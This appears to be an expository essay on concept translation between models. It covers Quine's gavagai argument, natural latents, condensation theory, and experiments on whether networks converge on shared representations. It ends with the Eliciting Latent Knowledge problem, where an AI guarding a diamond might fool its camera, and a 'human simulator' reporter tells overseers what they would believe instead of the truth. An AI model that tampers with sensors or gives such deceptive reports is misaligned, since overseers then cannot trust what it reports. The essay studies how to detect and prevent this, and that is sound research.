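In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who is learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might instead mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part and a stage, so the speaker would use the word on the same occasions whichever it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

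To find out whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits, the linguist could point at a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the local expression she uses for "is the same as" might mean "belongs with", which is true of two parts of one rabbit. Quine argued that she could always compensate for a change in one dictionary entry by changing others. Two dictionaries could then fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about what "gavagai" refers to.

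Quine later gave a general way to construct such rival interpretations, using what he called a proxy function. The function pairs every object x with an object f(x), and never pairs two objects with the same one. Each term then applies to f(x) whenever it used to apply to x. In one of his examples, f(x) is the whole universe except x. "Diamond" then applies to the universe minus any one diamond, and "in" relates two such remainders whenever the object missing from the first is inside the object missing from the second. "There is a diamond in that box" is true in exactly the same states as before.

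A proxy function changes what a sentence is about but not when it is true. If a factual claim is a set of states, the rival interpretations express the same claims, and someone deciding whether to open the box can ignore the difference. Quine also argued that two theories might fit all possible observations while positing quite different things to explain them. This is more troubling, because a distinction in one model might then have no counterpart in the other.

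### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can rule that out. They point out that translation usually works in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be far too few if they had to consider every possible referent. They must therefore rule out nearly all possible referents before they hear the word.

In the setup, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each model has its own latent variable. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Every claim about her variable would then translate into a claim about his. Wentworth and Lorell assume that:

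- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂.
- In each model, the latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂.

They call this last property mediation. A latent variable L mediates if the observables are independent given L:

P(x₁, x₂ | l) = P(x₁ | l) P(x₂ | l).

For example, a run of sixes makes another six more likely for someone who doesn't know how a die is loaded, but the rolls are independent for someone who does.

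L is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, insofar as each patch shows the colour. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

Temperature is the main physical example. Take two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature, each containing a great many molecules. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is approximately redundant. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other, so temperature also mediates between the chunks. The amount of heat isn't redundant in this way, because a cupful of bathwater is enough to measure how hot the bath is but not how much heat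 it holds.

The first theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. Because R is redundant, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Because M mediates, they are also independent given M. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. So for each value of M, R has only one value.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's mediates by assumption, so Bob's determines hers. The second theorem is that Alice's variable must be natural if Bob's is guaranteed to determine it, whichever mediating variable he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could equally use X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

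The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's variable may contain much more detail than Alice's. If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in their labels. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents often, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

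### Two chips from one stone

Real observations are rarely good enough to determine anything exactly. Suppose a cutter takes two chips from a stone, which is diamond or zirconia with equal probability, and tests each chip once. Each test is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. Alice's latent variable is the stone's material. It mediates exactly, because given the material, the result of one test doesn't help predict the other. It isn't quite redundant, because a single test leaves Alice only 99% sure of the material. Of the 1 bit of uncertainty she started with,

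−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits

remain.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results survive such errors. The uncertainty that Bob's variable can leave about Alice's is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error,

where the mediation error measures how far the observables are from being independent given Bob's variable. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, the limit here is about 0.16 bits. That is the uncertainty of someone with a credence of about 0.976 in one of the materials. Bob may never have thought about materials, but the value of his variable nearly settles whether the stone is diamond. He and Alice can match their labels by checking which test results each value predicts.

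More testing strengthens the guarantee. If the cutter tests each chip three times, with independent errors, and Alice and Bob treat each chip's three results as one observable, the redundancy error falls to about 0.0024 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way. For example, one roll of a loaded die gives little information about how it is loaded, but two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate. Poor tests weaken the guarantee. If each chip gets a single test that is wrong 10% of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, and Bob's variable might carry almost no information about the material.

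Theorem 1 also applies when one variable is much coarser than the other. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Unless the bias is close to 1/2, both batches almost certainly have the same majority. The redundancy error averages only 0.058 bits, so the exact bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

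### When the guarantee fails

The assumption that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way is easy to overlook. Suppose Bob's observables are the result of the first test and whether the two tests agree. He can recover both results from these, so he has the same data as Alice. If each test has a 1% error rate, the tests agree 98% of the time whatever the first result is, so Bob's two observables are independent and he needs no latent variable to connect them. His model makes the same predictions as Alice's but may contain nothing corresponding to the stone's material. Like "green" and "grue", the two descriptions draw the same distinctions but make different regularities look simple.

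Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always satisfy some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given the value that the two sides share. The chips fail this test as soon as errors are possible, because every combination of results can then occur, so the two sides are always equal only if both are the same constant. The tests usually agree, so they aren't independent given a constant. With 1% errors the material comes close to being a natural latent, but with 10% errors it is far from redundant, and a constant leaves about 0.32 bits of mutual information between the tests unexplained.

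Even where the guarantee holds, it establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The linguist also can't use the theorems to determine what "gavagai" refers to, because "a rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" are true in the same states, so a probabilistic model treats them as a single variable.

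### Condensation

A jeweller's model of her shop needs many latent variables, some relevant to every stone and others to only two or three. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of such variables. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by describing an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list. Each notebook behind the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

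With one big notebook, a guest with a single question would have to read material they don't need. Separate notebooks for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common, so a guest with several questions would read the same information more than once. A good arrangement puts shared information in a notebook tagged with exactly the questions that share it. Ordinary compression instead minimizes the length of the whole record, and it may leave no part readable without unpacking everything.

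In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, the answers are "given variables", and entropy replaces the length of the text. Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small case. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then an independent choice between two words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic is worth 1 bit and so is each choice of word, which makes 4 bits in total. The cost of a question, in bits, depends on how somebody files the topic:

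| Question about | Information in the answer | Each word stored separately | Topic has tags for all three words | Topic has tags for words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In the last arrangement, the entry for word 1 must repeat the topic, so any question that combines word 1 with another word takes too much work to answer.

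A condensation is perfect if answering any possible question requires reading exactly as much information as the answer contains. Eisenstat proved that if two perfect condensations have the same given variables, then for any group of questions, the notebooks tagged with every question in the group together contain the same information in both. The two condensations may still distribute that information differently among those notebooks. An approximate version of the theorem covers condensations that are close to perfect.

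The example of the two chips, with 1% test errors, shows how this relates to natural latents. The material goes in a notebook tagged for both tests, and each test's error goes in a separate notebook. To answer a question about one test, the clerk then has to fetch 1.081 bits, although the result contains only 1 bit. The extra 0.081 bits are exactly the redundancy error, because the clerk has to fetch the material, which the result doesn't quite determine.

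Condensation thus includes variables that matter to only one observation, such as the errors. Demski believes the theory of natural latents leaves these variables out. Condensation's given variables don't have to be observable, and can be concepts that two people already share. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, and wanted to describe what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. But the mathematics gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct, apart from their labels, so this difference in outlook doesn't show up in the theorems.

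Some data have no good condensation, even approximately. Suppose a lamp lights whenever two fair coins match. Any two of the three facts (how each coin landed and whether the lamp is lit) are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. Storing each fact in its own notebook takes 3 bits, but the three facts together contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third. Demski adds that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its results depend on a rather artificial rule for fetching notebooks.

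*Research directions in condensation* (2026) considers how closely two good but imperfect systems should match. If their latent variables apply to clearly different sets of observations, the variables should correspond one to one. Otherwise, each variable in one system may correspond to a small set of variables in the other. For example, two people could summarize a random walk by recording the walker's position at a few times and filling in the positions between them. If they choose different times, no entry in one record corresponds exactly to an entry in the other, but a few nearby entries in one give a good estimate of any entry in the other. A claim in one record about where the walker was at noon then translates into a claim about several variables in the other.

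### Tests of convergence

These theorems give conditions for agreement, but how far trained networks agree has to be measured by experiment. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of the world, which they called the platonic representation hypothesis. They gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language networks, then checked whether the pictures a vision network represented as most similar had captions that a language network also represented as most similar. Language networks that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision networks, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

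Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely converge. That claim seems too strong for pictures and text, since about five in six neighbours didn't match, but the upward trend supports a weaker claim.

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues got a more striking result with networks that represent texts as lists of numbers. They trained a program to convert one network's lists into another's without showing it any text that both networks had processed. Like de Blanc's maps, the conversion relied on structure alone. The converted lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the lists the second network produced itself, where 1 means they point in the same direction. However, the networks had learned from similar kinds of text, so the result is weak evidence about minds with very different experience.

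In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity between networks tend to rise with the networks' size, even when the networks have no more in common. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched to some extent in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close those items were. Matching neighbours might be enough to translate "this is more like a diamond than like a brick", but they don't guarantee that the boundary of "diamond" is in the same place in both networks.

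None of these experiments measured natural latents or condensation. Kirchner made a start by computing condensation scores for three ways of splitting a network's activations into features: sparse autoencoders, which learn features that are rarely active; principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most; and random directions, as a control. On artificial data with seven known shared features, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true features. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories.

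Principal components did better than the autoencoder when the network had to recognize which of 50 words had appeared at the start of a sequence. Kirchner allowed each method only four yes-or-no features for this. The autoencoder used them to detect four particular words, so it couldn't tell the others apart, while principal components divided the whole list into rough groups. The score therefore depends on whether the features suit the structure of the data. Kirchner didn't test Eisenstat's main prediction, that two systems with good scores will agree, but suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points.

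### The diamond in the vault

A network might contain a variable for a diamond without anyone knowing how to read that variable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a program that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses a camera's past images and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. The program then searches for a plan whose predicted images look good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

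To predict the images correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases that they understand. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people don't understand.

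Two very different reporters would fit those training answers equally well. A direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person who saw the images would believe. The two give the same answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still in the vault. Mistakes in the training answers would favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

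Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make training favour the translator, and then for cases where each would fail. One idea is to penalize complicated reporters, because the simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows and its variables become less like ours, while the simulator stays the same size. It is harder to find a case where a penalty on computation time fails, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They leave open whether this penalty would work.

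They also consider favouring reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's calculation, before it works out the images. Suppose a robber rigs the camera so that nobody will ever detect a theft, then steals the diamond. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes that either the diamond will stay in the room or people will believe that it has. That reporter would answer "yes" as soon as the predictor had worked out that the robber would rig the camera.

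The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical images. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would penalize a pure simulator, but a reporter could also get the reward by adding an irrelevant detail that differs between the two situations.

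*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of what each agent can observe. A variable may be latent for the developers even though the system they are training can observe it. The developers can't make a training objective depend directly on that variable because they have no measurements of it. Better tools can later make it observable. For example, a jeweller who can't tell moissanite from diamond with a thermal tester can do so with a microscope.

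According to *Core assumptions of ELK*, the problem is solvable only if the diamond is a natural concept for both people and the predictor. Otherwise the predictor might contain nothing that naturally distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are one way to check this assumption. While the camera works, early and late images each reveal whether the diamond is there, so its presence is close to a natural latent. After a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the late images no longer depend on the diamond. Two models can then agree about every image but disagree about the diamond. The predictor might even stop tracking the diamond, since its only task is to predict images.

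A scale under the diamond would help if the predictor's account of its readings matched people's and the thief hadn't tampered with the scale too. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than a powerful program can fool.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar probabilistic model and the main task is to find how it corresponds to the human one. Its standard example is a machine that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but it describes such a neat mismatch as unlikely. The greater concern is networks whose internal variables don't resemble any concept a person would recognize. One proposal is to search for improvements to the human model until it predicts as well as the machine. In the worst case,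 the best model would have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", and it would be unclear how people could use it to answer questions about anything except the images.

### Can a program extend a human concept safely?

Some readers of the report suspected that no automatic method could identify human concepts safely from a limited set of examples. They considered a method that receives correct answers for a set of easy cases and produces a reporter. The reporter is safe if it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and useful if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

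Every new "yes" from a method like this is certain to be correct, so researchers could add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If each round produced a suitable predictor, the process would not stop until it had covered every case.

The readers found this hard to believe, because people extend their concepts to strange cases partly according to what they care about. Suppose a surgical robot turns somebody's dog into its mirror image. All its organs work, but it will starve because the molecules in its food have the wrong handedness for its body. An owner who asked only whether the dog was healthy wouldn't want the answer "yes". A diamond, by contrast, loses nothing by being mirrored. If the easy cases contained only plain facts, it is unclear how the method could have learned that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

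Critics replied that the argument relies on two different sets of cases, starting with those where the question has an objective answer and ending with those where its meaning is unclear. If the unclear cases are excluded, the method never has to answer them, and if they are included, there was never much reason to expect a suitable predictor for every larger set of cases. The people who made the argument answered that the method would still have to recognize where the clear cases end, which also depends on human values. They acknowledged that they had no formal proof of impossibility and hadn't shown that the repeated process would converge.

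The critics have the better case for questions about diamonds. In the dog example, the owner asks the wrong question, since "Will it be able to eat?" has a plain answer that would have revealed the problem. And a reporter that can answer "ambiguous", as suggested for the reassembled diamond, could give that answer when asked whether a crystal of carbon-14 is a diamond and still report correctly that a thief has taken an ordinary diamond from the vault.
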